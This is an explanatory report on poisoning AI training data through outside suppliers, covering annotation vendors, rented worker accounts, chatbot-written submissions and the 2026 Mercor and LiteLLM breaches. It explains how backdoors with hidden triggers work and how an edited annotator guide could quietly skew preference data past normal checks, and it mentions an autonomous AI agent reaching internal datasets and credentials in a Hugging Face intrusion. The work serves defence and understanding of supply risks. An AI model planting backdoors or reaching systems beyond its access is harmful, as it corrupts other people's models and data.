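# Poisoned training data from outside suppliers: annotation firms, dataset vendors and model-generated text

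## What training data companies buy and how it shapes a model

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of an AI model's training data to change how the model behaves. Anyone can post a poisoned page on the open web and wait for an AI company to copy it. But AI companies also buy training data, or generate it with models that other companies built, and they use much of it in the late stages of training, which shape a model's tone and habits. Data vendors are outside companies that make, label or sell data for customers to train their models on. They pay annotators to label data, write example answers or judge a model's answers. Someone who can alter the data on its way from the annotator to the customer may be able to change how the customer's model behaves.

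In the eleven months to April 2026, about 50,000 people had access to the platforms that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses to collect human feedback, and they produced about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an account of the company's own risk report. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people.

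### The stages of training and what outsiders supply

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers that turns text into probabilities for the next word. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs trillions of words through it, mostly from the web, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the numbers so that the words that actually came next become slightly more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it is a poor assistant because it may well continue a question with more questions. The next stage, post-training, teaches it to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. In a notice about its training, Anthropic describes two parts of this stage. Human reviewers judge several of the model's responses to the same prompt, and further fine-tuning gives the model examples of appropriate outputs. Most of what vendors sell goes into post-training.

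The oldest product is the label, a short tag on an existing item, such as "cat", "spam" or "medical advice". A classifier is trained to reproduce the labels it is given, so a wrong label teaches it a wrong answer. Chatbot developers still use labels, often to train separate models rather than the chatbot itself. They can use labelled web pages to train a filter that selects pages for pretraining, and labelled conversations to train a safeguard that blocks dangerous requests.

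Instruction data consists of prompts paired with example answers for the model to imitate. The training arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, but the text is now an ideal reply, and the model learns every regular feature of the replies, including their length, their tone and what they decline to do. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news portal, follows a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who took such work from Mercor, a San Francisco data vendor, after AI had automated much of her previous job. Several hundred people on her project wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, along with an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of what made it ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Nobody told Katya whose model she was helping to train, and her managers referred only to "the client".

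Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a judgment of which is better. Kim, in *Mercor*, a profile of the company, gives the example of physicians who rank competing chains of diagnostic reasoning. No developer can ask a physician about every answer that a model produces during training, so it commonly trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the judgments. The reward model gives every answer a score. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the usual formula for the probability that a judge prefers A is

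1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88%. The reward model is trained to give scores that make the annotators' judgments as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot by trial and score, pushing it towards answers that the reward model rates highly. The judgments therefore affect answers that no annotator saw. If the annotators favored confident prose, the reward model will tend to score confident answers higher on every subject. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimization is the best-known method of this kind.

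The newest product is a task with a grader, which is a program, model or person that scores a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Software was the natural place to start because a computer can check whether code runs. As 凤凰网 points out, a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy has no such test, and AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write one. The professionals usually write a rubric, a list of criteria that a second model can apply to each attempt. According to Kim, the rubrics in a benchmark that Mercor built for banking, consulting, law and medicine averaged 29 criteria per task. Vendors also build reinforcement learning environments, the settings where the tasks happen, such as a simulated help desk with tickets, customer histories and rules for escalating complaints.

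A grader acts on a model differently from an example answer, because the model learns only from its own attempts and the grader's scores determine which of them it will repeat. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a task, and the grader gives two of them a score of 1 and the rest 0, for an average of 0.25. In one common scheme, the training step makes the two successful attempts more probable, in proportion to their lead of 0.75 over the average, and the six failures less probable, in proportion to their shortfall of 0.25. A faulty grader therefore does harm by rewarding something the model happened to try.

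Any of these products can also be synthetic data, which is written by a model instead of a person. The model that writes it is the teacher and the model that learns from it is the student, and the two may belong to different companies. A teacher can write example answers, compare pairs or draft rubrics. Some vendors sell synthetic data openly, but 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the boom in Chinese data companies, repeats accounts of sellers marketing it with an expert's endorsement.

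### The market in 2026

Mercor is the vendor with the fullest public figures. It began in 2023 as a recruiting site, and in November 2026 it raised money at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of October 2025. Its annualized revenue had passed $2 billion in June, and it draws on a network of more than 5 million experts, according to Riley's *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (2026). Only 30,000 contractors work at any one time, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), and together they receive more than $4 million a day. Kim gives about the same headcount for October 2025, but daily pay of just over $1.5 million. If the two counts mean the same thing, contractors on average now work far more hours, or earn far more per hour, than a year ago.

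The customers are few and large. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, which came to $614 million, was from companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models under most AI products. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026) summarizes the financial document behind these figures, which the news site The Information obtained. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all clients, so competitors share a supplier. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors.

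Its main rival, Surge AI, matches more than a million labellers and experts to customers' projects and has contracts with most of the highest-valued frontier developers, according to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*. Surge had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, against about $870 million for Scale AI, which built the industry's largest labelling platform. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Meta's competitors OpenAI and Google stopped buying from Scale. Kim reports all of this and also describes several smaller vendors, including Turing, Handshake and micro1. Investors have kept funding the field. Snorkel AI raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion in September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*).

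China has a similar trade, perhaps six months to a year behind. 虎嗅网 describes UniPat, a company less than a year old that was reportedly negotiating a $2.5 billion valuation, and quotes prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a single record of a user's behaviour in an application. The six largest Chinese developers also spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor is planning an Asian office partly to win more Chinese developers as customers.

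Expert work has grown alongside mass labelling but has not replaced it. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, contrasts firms such as Labelbox, which supply labelled data in general, with firms such as Mercor, which recruit specialists and turn their knowledge into training material. He argues that developers scraped most of the web many training runs ago, and that their models still do badly in fields the web covers thinly. Educated non-specialists are still in demand. In November 2026 the science writer John Horgan received an invitation to join Mercor's network of generalists, who "write prompts and reference answers" and grade a model's general reasoning. He published the invitation in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan 2026).

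Developers hire some of these people themselves. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists internal data generation among Anthropic's sources, and Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) describes how Alibaba and ByteDance run their own platforms, Siriser and Xpert, which pay professionals 100 to 500 yuan per task. But a developer may want radiologists for one project and corporate lawyers for the next, and ordinary recruiters take months to find specialists, whereas a vendor has already interviewed them. A developer that uses a vendor also doesn't have to find other work for staff when a project stops, as Katya's did two days after she joined, never to resume.

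### Bought data and the open web

Anthropic's *Model training notice* lists public web pages, third-party datasets and users' conversations as separate sources of training data. Anyone can publish a poisoned web page, but the developer's crawler has to find it and the filters have to let it through, and even then it is one page among billions. Far fewer people can alter a commissioned dataset, but each item in it counts for more, because the dataset is small and the customer has chosen it, paid for it and intends to use it.

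The boundary is not exact, because the category of third-party datasets in Anthropic's notice also includes free collections that anyone can download. *Data*, an entry in the D3FEND security catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE, describes how an attacker can compromise a large public dataset or target a private one while an outside labelling service is still working on it.

### Poisoning, backdoors and careless work

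Suppose a company building a cooking assistant buys 10,000 example answers from a vendor. Someone at the vendor rewrites a few hundred of them so that the assistant recommends one brand of olive oil whenever oil comes up. The company has a fair chance of noticing this kind of data poisoning, because every user who asks about frying will see the recommendation.

A backdoor is harder to notice. It is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. In the cooking example, the culprit might slip in some rhyming answers, all to questions that mention one invented village. The village's name becomes the trigger for the backdoor, so the assistant rhymes when the name appears and answers normally otherwise. A tester who has never heard of the village has no reason to type its name.

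Researchers measure such attacks by their attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which a poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. If the assistant rhymes in answer to 180 of 200 test questions that contain the village's name, the rate is 90%. Researchers also need to measure how often it rhymes when the name is absent, because an assistant that rhymes in every answer has no backdoor. Rates from different experiments are hard to compare when one team counts a single wrong word as success and another counts only full compliance with a harmful request.

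In computer security, confidentiality means that data has stayed hidden from outsiders, and integrity means that it has stayed unaltered. If a rival copies the 10,000 answers, the vendor has lost confidentiality, but the assistant's cooking advice is no worse. If someone changes "teaspoon" to "tablespoon" wherever an answer mentions salt, the data has lost its integrity, even if no outsider reads it. By Kannegieter's account, the theft that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have carried out at Mercor in March 2026 was a loss of confidentiality.

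Most of the bad data that customers find is probably not deliberate sabotage. Chinese developers have begun to test purchases by ablation, training with and without a batch and comparing the results, and 虎嗅网 reports that some have blacklisted vendors after finding their data a mess. Graders are just as prone to honest error. The same article says OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems with automatic tests, after checking 138 of the problems and finding material faults in 59.4% of them.

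Poisoning differs from carelessness in intent, which can't be seen in a file. Careless errors usually vary in direction and make a model a little worse at everything, which an ablation can detect. A poisoner picks changes that all push the model the same way, and may make each one look like good work. But careless errors can be consistent too. A hurried annotator who always prefers the longer of two answers will push a model towards long answers as surely as a saboteur would, and a customer who sees only the judgments may be unable to tell whether the annotator was careless or malicious.

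## What a buyer of training data takes on trust

A customer rarely sees how a bought record was made. One of the 10,000 example answers that the cooking-assistant company bought, for instance, contains a question about how to rescue a split hollandaise sauce, an ideal reply, and a list of what makes the reply ideal. The record passes several injection points on its way to the training run, which are places where someone outside the company can change what the model learns from.

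### From the order to the training run

The customer starts by writing instructions on what the questions should cover, how long the replies should be and what qualifications the writers need. The vendor turns these into a guide for its workers. Changing the guide is the easiest way to alter the data, because hundreds of honest people will then carry out the change. Workers who remember the earlier version might notice, and so might a customer who reads the workers' copy. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Scale AI kept such documents for Google, Meta and xAI in files that anyone with the link could open, and some were editable.

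Next the vendor finds the writers, sometimes through another firm. Katya, the writer in 凤凰网's feature, clicked on an advertisement from a company called Crossing Hurdles and landed on Mercor's site, where an AI interviewer later asked her about her CV. After some weeks Mercor offered her work if she accepted a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer. A recruiter influences who writes the hollandaise answer but never handles the answer itself. The vendor can notice if a recruiter keeps sending bad candidates, but the customer may not know that the recruiter exists.

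The contractor then picks a task from a dashboard. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes this step, drawing on leaked documents about an OpenAI project to improve ChatGPT's replies. The contractor reads a real user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques several replies. Nearly all the value of a record comes from the contractor, who is also best placed to corrupt it. A reviewer would probably catch an obvious error, such as a hollandaise recipe without eggs, but has no reason to object to a recipe that names a particular brand of butter.

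The answer also passes through the writer's own software. A grammar checker may rephrase it, a chatbot may write all of it, and a browser extension with permission to change web pages could alter it as the writer submits it. The writer may never see the extension's change, and the vendor receives only the altered version.

Other workers then review the record and can correct, approve or reject it. Rejections also change the dataset. For example, a reviewer who rejects every reply that mentions margarine makes the assistant more likely to favour butter. A second reviewer might catch a bad edit, but nobody will spot a pattern of rejections unless the vendor keeps the rejected records and counts them.

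Finally the vendor merges the records into a file, stores it and sends it to the customer. At this stage an employee or an intruder can change thousands of answers at once. The workers will not see their answers again, and the customer usually has no earlier copy to compare with the delivery. Once the customer has trained a model on the file, the hollandaise answer is one of thousands that each changed the model slightly, and nobody can find it by looking at the model.

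### What the customer has to believe

A trust assumption is something a customer must believe about a supplier because the customer does not check it. The hollandaise record depends on five such assumptions.

| Assumption | What must be true | What the customer usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The person doing the task is the person whose identity, location and qualifications the vendor checked | The vendor's description of its workforce, perhaps with a number for each worker |
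| Own work | That person wrote the answer or made the judgment, and did not hand the task to a chatbot or to somebody else | The finished text or score, perhaps with the time it took |
| Honesty | The person gave the answer that they thought best fitted the instructions | Whether the answer looks reasonable |
| Independent review | The reviewer is someone other than the writer, has no reason to favour the writer, and really does judge the record | A mark saying that the record passed |
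| Equal standards | Every firm and person that handles the record applies the checks that the vendor promised | A contract with the vendor alone |

Large customers can negotiate for more than the right-hand column shows, but the contracts are private, so it is hard to know how many do.

The assumptions can fail separately. A chemist working under a cousin's name may write excellent answers, while one whose documents are all in order may paste answers from a chatbot. But if a worker's identity is false, the other failures are harder to fix. Vendors usually respond to bad work by removing the worker, which achieves little if the same person can return under another name.

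### Accounts for sale and for rent

Annotation platforms pay according to the worker's country, so somebody in Kenya can earn more through an account registered in Canada or Italy. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies the social effects of algorithms, describes two ways people profit from this difference. Some sell verified accounts, while others keep the account and let a "tasker" abroad do the work for a share of the pay. Advertisements for these arrangements cover several platforms, including Prolific, which supplies people for academic studies. Outlier, Scale AI's platform for chatbot work, appears most often.

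AlgorithmWatch's reporters investigated the trade in Outlier accounts by posing as participants. Posing as a Spanish resident, they let a man with a Kenyan phone number start opening an account in that name, but stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification. The man said he obtained ten such accounts a day. They also paid $100 in two instalments for a finished account, but received only a demand for another $50. Then they posed as an account owner looking for a tasker and offered 40% of the earnings. Six people in Kenya discussed the offer. One sent images, with dates and project names, of an Italian account he had been using. Another said the Canadian owner of his account gave him 50%. A third, who claimed to run a team, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

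The evidence that accounts are rented is stronger than the evidence that they are sold. At least one seller was a swindler, and the reporters never saw a bought account work. The taskers wanted a job, so they had reason to exaggerate their experience, but some of them could show the accounts they had worked on.

The size of the trade is unknown. According to Briefly's *AI training is booming*, a Business Insider investigation found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts, and Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters flagged them. The number of groups doesn't show how many accounts were sold or how many training records came from those accounts.

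Account rental is hard to stop because an identity check ties an account to a document, and the document's rightful owner will willingly complete the check. The vendor also needs to know who is using the account months later. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it also uses "real-time behavioral signals" to detect fraud, and an American student in Germany who works for the company had noticed it banning many more people.

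Stricter checks seem to work, though they come late. *How TikTok Killed the Outlier AI Hustle* (Ukoh, 2026) describes Nigerian workers who evaded Outlier's location limits for months. Outlier demanded government identification only after people posted instructions for evading the limits on TikTok and many newcomers followed them. The demand froze thousands of accounts, including those of the experienced workers who had gone unnoticed.

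Monitoring workers more closely also creates legal risk. On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe about how Outlier handles its workers' data. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale AI rejected the complaints the next day, saying it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. No regulator has found wrongdoing. If the complaints succeed, Outlier may have to give up some of the identity checks and screen monitoring that make renting an account risky.

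### Work handed to a chatbot

Workers who are honest about who they are may still let a chatbot do the task. Researchers have mostly studied this on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, two marketplaces where anyone can hire people for small online jobs. Their estimates of how common it is range from 1% to over 80%.

The first estimates of how many crowd workers use language models came from summarizing text, a task that invites cheating because it is tedious and a chatbot can do it easily. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarize abstracts of medical papers. They estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognize machine-written summaries. Weeks later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention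 of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the same kind of task to 168 people on Prolific and found a rate of about a third.

The researchers then asked 720 more people for summaries under varying conditions. Asking workers not to use a language model, and showing the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy the text, cut the estimated rate of use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Using strict criteria, such as an impossibly short working time or leftovers from ChatGPT's web page in the pasted text, the researchers identified 31 workers who had used a model. Only 11 of them admitted it.

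The experiment's most awkward result for a buyer of data is that the summaries that looked machine-written were more complete. They kept 40.1% of the abstracts' essential keywords, against 31.2% for those that looked human, so a vendor that scored its workers on completeness would have promoted the people who were pasting from a chatbot. The machine-written summaries were also much more alike, so if many workers pasted from the same chatbot, its quirks would add up across a dataset. A customer that trained a model on that dataset would in effect be using the chatbot as a teacher model, without having chosen it or knowing about it.

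The choice of platform can matter more than the task. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) describe running the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They flagged 8% of the participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk for signs such as pasted text. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers could not confirm any single case with certainty, but chance cannot explain a gap that wide. All the participants had approval rates above 98%, so the platforms' reputation scores had failed to screen out the people pasting answers. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of the participants also came from closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some may have been the same person or one organized group.

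The newest and largest study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), gives a far lower figure. The researchers persuaded 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly to donate their chat histories and Prolific records, then matched the two by time, so they did not have to guess from style or keystrokes. ChatGPT had contributed to 7,100 of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, or 1%. About 68% of the people had used it for a submission at least once, but 21 of them, the top 5%, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, an average of more than 200 each. The rate did not rise detectably over the three years.

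Participants were paid for 99.6% of their AI-assisted work, almost the same share as for the rest. In 60 cases the chats contained instructions forbidding AI, and participants were paid in all 60. About half of the assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or another short fixed answer, and Prolific's optional detector checks only free text. Preference judgments are also short fixed answers, so they give a reader no prose to inspect.

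The 1% and the 33% are compatible, because the 1% is an average over all work on Prolific, much of it quick and easy, while the 33% comes from a single laborious writing task. Writing example answers for a chatbot is closer to the laborious task, and Sehgal and colleagues found that help from ChatGPT was more common in longer and better-paid submissions. The 1% may also be too low even for Prolific, because three quarters of the donors regularly used other AI services whose histories the researchers did not collect. On the other hand, expert annotators are interviewed and monitored, and they risk losing a good income. The true rate at the large vendors is probably above 1% for long written work, but nobody has published a measurement.

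Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 people. One had been fired for using AI, and another said that people "are let go for it all the time". Mercor, which employed two of the three, replied that its contracts forbid the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. The dismissals show that some contractors use AI and that somebody checks for it, but the number who go undetected is unknown.

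Reviewers rely mostly on their own judgment to spot chatbot-written work. According to a document that Cox obtained, reviewers on these projects should judge the overall pattern of a person's work, avoid automatic detectors because they are unreliable, and never explain their suspicions to the worker, who would learn what to hide. Telltale signs include repeated words, heavy use of dashes and very fast completion. Academic buyers also rely largely on judgment. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had paid crowd workers for written text, and 44 had noticed chatbot answers, most often from the writing style. About 14% of those 44 had kept such answers in their data without treating them differently.

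### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

The fullest account of workers who did not try to do the task well concerns Scale AI. In 2025 the magazine Inc. used internal documents and interviews to report on the company's work on Bard, the Google chatbot that later became Gemini. Landymore retells the report in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. The project, called Bulba Experts, was supposed to employ experts in their fields. Between March 2023 and April 2024 it received large amounts of what the documents call spam, which covered gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT.

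At Scale, most of the assumptions that buyers take on trust failed together. A former manager who oversaw the review of submissions at Remotasks, another Scale platform, told Inc. that customers asked for people with certain degrees and that nobody verified the degrees. Scale's staff once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team, which had too few reviewers to track them all down. Some of the people Scale banned disguised their location and returned. The company also barred workers from whole countries, including Kenya and Pakistan, which would have shut out honest Kenyans while doing little to stop anyone with a rented Canadian account. Supervisors were advised to run submissions through an automatic detector of the kind that reviewers on OpenAI's projects are now forbidden to use.

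Scale disputes the account. Its spokesperson, Joe Osborne, called the story full of inaccuracies and said the company had safeguards "to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers" (quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management*, 2025). The reply and the documents can both be true, because the documents concern what workers submitted and Osborne was talking about what Scale delivered. Former workers complained that many spammers got paid, but this does not show that spam reached customers, because a vendor can pay for a record and then delete it.

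Only Scale and perhaps Google could test the reply, because that would require comparing the submissions with the delivered files. People who worked on the project said they could not catch all the spam, which is a reason to doubt the reply. But nobody has shown that any of the spam reached Bard's training data or made Bard worse.

### Who reviews, and who else is involved

The Scale case is also relevant to independent review. A reviewer with far too many submissions to read may pass a bad record without being dishonest, and the customer still sees it marked as passed.

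Independence is harder to judge. On OpenAI's projects the reviewers are contractors too, and Cox describes Slack channels where people post a suspicious example and ask one another whether AI wrote it. This probably helps them catch chatbot use, but it also means that they don't judge the work separately. The trade in accounts creates a bigger danger. The man who complained to AlgorithmWatch about his 40 blocked accounts could, if his story is true, have filled several places on one project. Vendors often give the same question to several workers and compare the answers, but the comparison is of little use if one person wrote them all. No published case shows anyone reviewing their own work through a second account, but a vendor cannot rule this out unless it knows who is using its accounts.

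The assumption of equal standards is the hardest to test, because outsiders seldom know which firms take part. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they used, according to SOMO, a Dutch organization that researches multinational companies. A tasker working on a rented account is also a kind of subcontractor, but one with no contract and no checks. AlgorithmWatch calls this "chain lengthening". The vendor may keep all its promises about the firms it hired and still deliver answers from people it doesn't know about.

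### Cheating for pay and poisoning

Nearly everyone in these cases seems to have wanted money. The taskers wanted foreign wages, the spammers wanted pay without work, and the people who pasted from ChatGPT wanted to finish sooner. Their conduct is strong evidence that vendors have often had weak control over who supplies their data and how, but not that anyone used that weakness to train a chosen behaviour into a model.

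A contractor who had worked on models for several AI companies told Cox that they sometimes paid no attention and chose answers at random, and sometimes picked the worst answer to sabotage the training. The sabotage was data poisoning in intent, though it was crude and not aimed at producing any particular behaviour. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating answers. This is a single anonymous confession, and nobody has traced a change in any model to it.

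Someone who wants to poison the data could use the same openings. OpenAI (2025) has already banned accounts that appeared to be preparing fraudulent applications for remote jobs, in a way consistent with North Korean schemes. A deliberate attacker might well be harder to catch than a spammer, because reviewers look for haste, gibberish and recycled phrases, which are mostly signs of someone saving effort. The attacker could work slowly, write well and leave most of the answers alone.

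## When a data vendor is breached: stolen data and altered data

Someone who wants to change a vendor's data could break in instead of getting work there as an annotator. In March 2026 intruders got into Mercor's systems and downloaded data. Mercor has described in general terms what they took but has not said whether they changed anything.

### How the attackers reached Mercor

The attack came through LiteLLM, a free software library that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. Developers can install it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site that distributes Python code.

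LiteLLM was itself a victim. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to March 19, when a group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a program that scans code for security flaws. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), describes what likely happened next. LiteLLM's build and publishing system ran Trivy without fixing which version to use, and the passwords for publishing LiteLLM were stored in the same environment. The tampered scanner read the passwords, and the attackers used them to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI.

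These versions searched any computer that ran them for passwords, cloud-service keys and database credentials, and sent what they found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The company that first reported the problem found it by luck. A mistake in the malicious code made it launch itself repeatedly until an engineer's machine crashed, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

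Published accounts disagree about the date and length of the exposure. LiteLLM, FutureSearch and Datadog date the upload to March 24. Others give March 27, perhaps confusing it with the tampering with another package, Telnyx, which Datadog dates to that day. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives a start time of 10:39 UTC and says the malicious versions were available for "about 40 minutes". PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and NHS Digital's alert to British health organizations gives just under three hours.

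PyPI is best placed to know, because it received the upload and imposed the quarantine. Its download figures also rule out the shorter time of 40 minutes. It counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. It estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute across all versions, so 40 minutes would have produced at most 68,000 downloads. The exposure therefore lasted about two and a half hours, from 10:39 UTC until shortly after 13:00.

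The quarantine stopped new installations but did not invalidate passwords the attackers already had. Mercor told affected contractors in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent on June 25, that an intruder had access to some of its systems between March 24 and 30, and that it quickly detected and blocked the activity. ClaimDepot, a site that tracks legal claims, reports that somebody offered Mercor's database for sale on Telegram on March 30. The published dates do not show whether Mercor found the intruder before the advertisement appeared.

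LiteLLM rebuilt its publishing system after March, but attackers got through again on October 21. LiteLLM (2026) found that this time its own system had built, signed and published the malicious version, so checking the signature would not have revealed a problem.

### What the attackers claimed and what Mercor confirmed

Lapsus$, a group known for stealing data and extorting its owners, said it had Mercor's data. It published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The samples suggest that Lapsus$ had some real data, but not how much. Nolan reports that the group claimed to have as much as four terabytes, while The Record, a security news site, reports that it claimed hundreds of gigabytes. Researchers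 at the security firm Wiz think TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$, which would explain how Lapsus$ got the data.

At first, Mercor told Nolan that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, and TechInformed reported that its spokesperson declined to say whether anyone had taken customers' or contractors' data. Mercor said more on June 25, in the notice to contractors and in a public update (Mercor, 2026). The sizes in the middle column below come from court filings and the hackers' claims, as collected in The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

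| Material | Claims by the attackers, plaintiffs or unconfirmed reports | What Mercor confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Between hundreds of gigabytes and four terabytes | An intruder downloaded data; no amount given |
| Source code | 939 gigabytes | Nothing either way |
| Contractors | A 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents | Sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts |
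| Customers | Datasets and details of secret AI projects | A "very limited" impact, with details given to each customer privately |
| Employees | A large amount of data | No employee data affected |

The two sides may disagree less about contractors than it appears. The first lawsuit, filed on April 1, put the number of people exposed at more than 40,000. Forty thousand is less than 1% of five million, which a company could fairly call a limited subset.

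Customers worried more about their own secrets. Mercor works for several competing developers, so a thief could have learned how each one selects data and instructs annotators. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely and later said it had ended the relationship after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated. It said the breach did not affect its users' data and that it was still looking into its proprietary datasets, Benzinga reported. Anthropic had made no public comment by early April.

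In its June update, Mercor said that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us". That is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure, unless Mercor did not count Meta as a frontier lab. The breach had also led to at least seven class actions by late April, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that, despite the breach, Mercor had at least one investor offer by July at the valuation it reached in November.

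### Whether anyone changed Mercor's data

Whether the intruder could have altered data depends partly on what the stolen credentials allowed. Some cloud keys only allow reading files, while others also allow overwriting and deleting them. Mercor has not said publicly which kind the intruder had. In both of its June statements, it discussed access and downloads but not alteration. No customer appears to have said publicly that it checked its deliveries for changes. Some customers may know more, since Mercor gave each of them its own findings.

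Mercor said that many customers use their own platforms instead of Mercor's. This would have limited both theft and tampering, because answers that contractors type into a customer's platform may never reach Mercor's servers. An intruder could still have tampered with such a project by changing its instructions or using a contractor's login, if Mercor stored them.

Some of the data that Mercor did hold is easier to check than the rest. The intruder could not reach files that a customer had received before March 24. If a record was finished but not yet delivered, Mercor could compare it with a backup from before the break-in. But a record a contractor wrote during the intrusion has no earlier copy, unless Mercor logged each submission somewhere the intruder could not reach.

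Contractors could have done a lot of work in those seven days. If their daily pay in March was between the figures for October 2025 and November 2026, they earned between $10 million and $28 million over that period, although an unknown share of that was for work on customers' own platforms.

A breached company can say publicly whether it has found signs that its data was altered. Hugging Face, whose site hosts models and datasets for anyone to download, had an intrusion in July 2026 in which an autonomous AI agent reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Readers learn from this that the company checked, but it does not prove that nothing changed, and it does not cover the internal datasets that the agent reached.

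### Scale AI's editable instructions

Scale AI left client documents open to anyone with the link, and some were editable, so an outsider could have altered them without breaking in. Business Insider found the documents in June 2025, and nobody has reported that an outsider altered any.

An outsider with that access can corrupt a dataset by editing the annotators' guide, without editing any labels. Suppose the cooking-assistant company orders 10,000 judgments between pairs of answers. The guide tells annotators to choose the more accurate recipe and, if two are equally accurate, the clearer one. The outsider changes "clearer" to "more detailed". If 3,000 pairs are equally accurate, and in half of those the clearer answer is the less detailed one, the edit reverses 1,500 judgments. Training then pushes the assistant towards long-winded recipes.

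The usual quality checks would not catch the change. Annotators would agree with one another, and reviewers would approve their judgments, because they all follow the same guide. Even a customer that read the workers' copy might miss the change, because a vendor's guide normally differs from the order. The outsider could also restore the old wording a week later. Online documents often keep a history of edits, but someone would need a reason to check it.

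Even a guide that outsiders can read but not edit is useful to a poisoner, because it shows what reviewers look for. Someone who has studied it can write bad answers that meet its criteria. The same is true of any instructions that the intruders took from Mercor, so a theft can help someone alter data later.

### Fireworks AI and the tampered extension

Unlike an annotation firm, Fireworks AI runs and fine-tunes models for other companies, so it may hold their prompts, their datasets and keys to their systems. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two break-ins in October 2026. Fireworks discovered the first on October 6 and blamed a well-known criminal group that steals for money. The attackers took account and billing information, along with secrets such as access keys. On October 23, attackers broke into a cloud provider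 that hosted some of Fireworks' research machines. The next day they went through the provider to reach those machines, ran a job of their own, and obtained datasets and other AI-related data.

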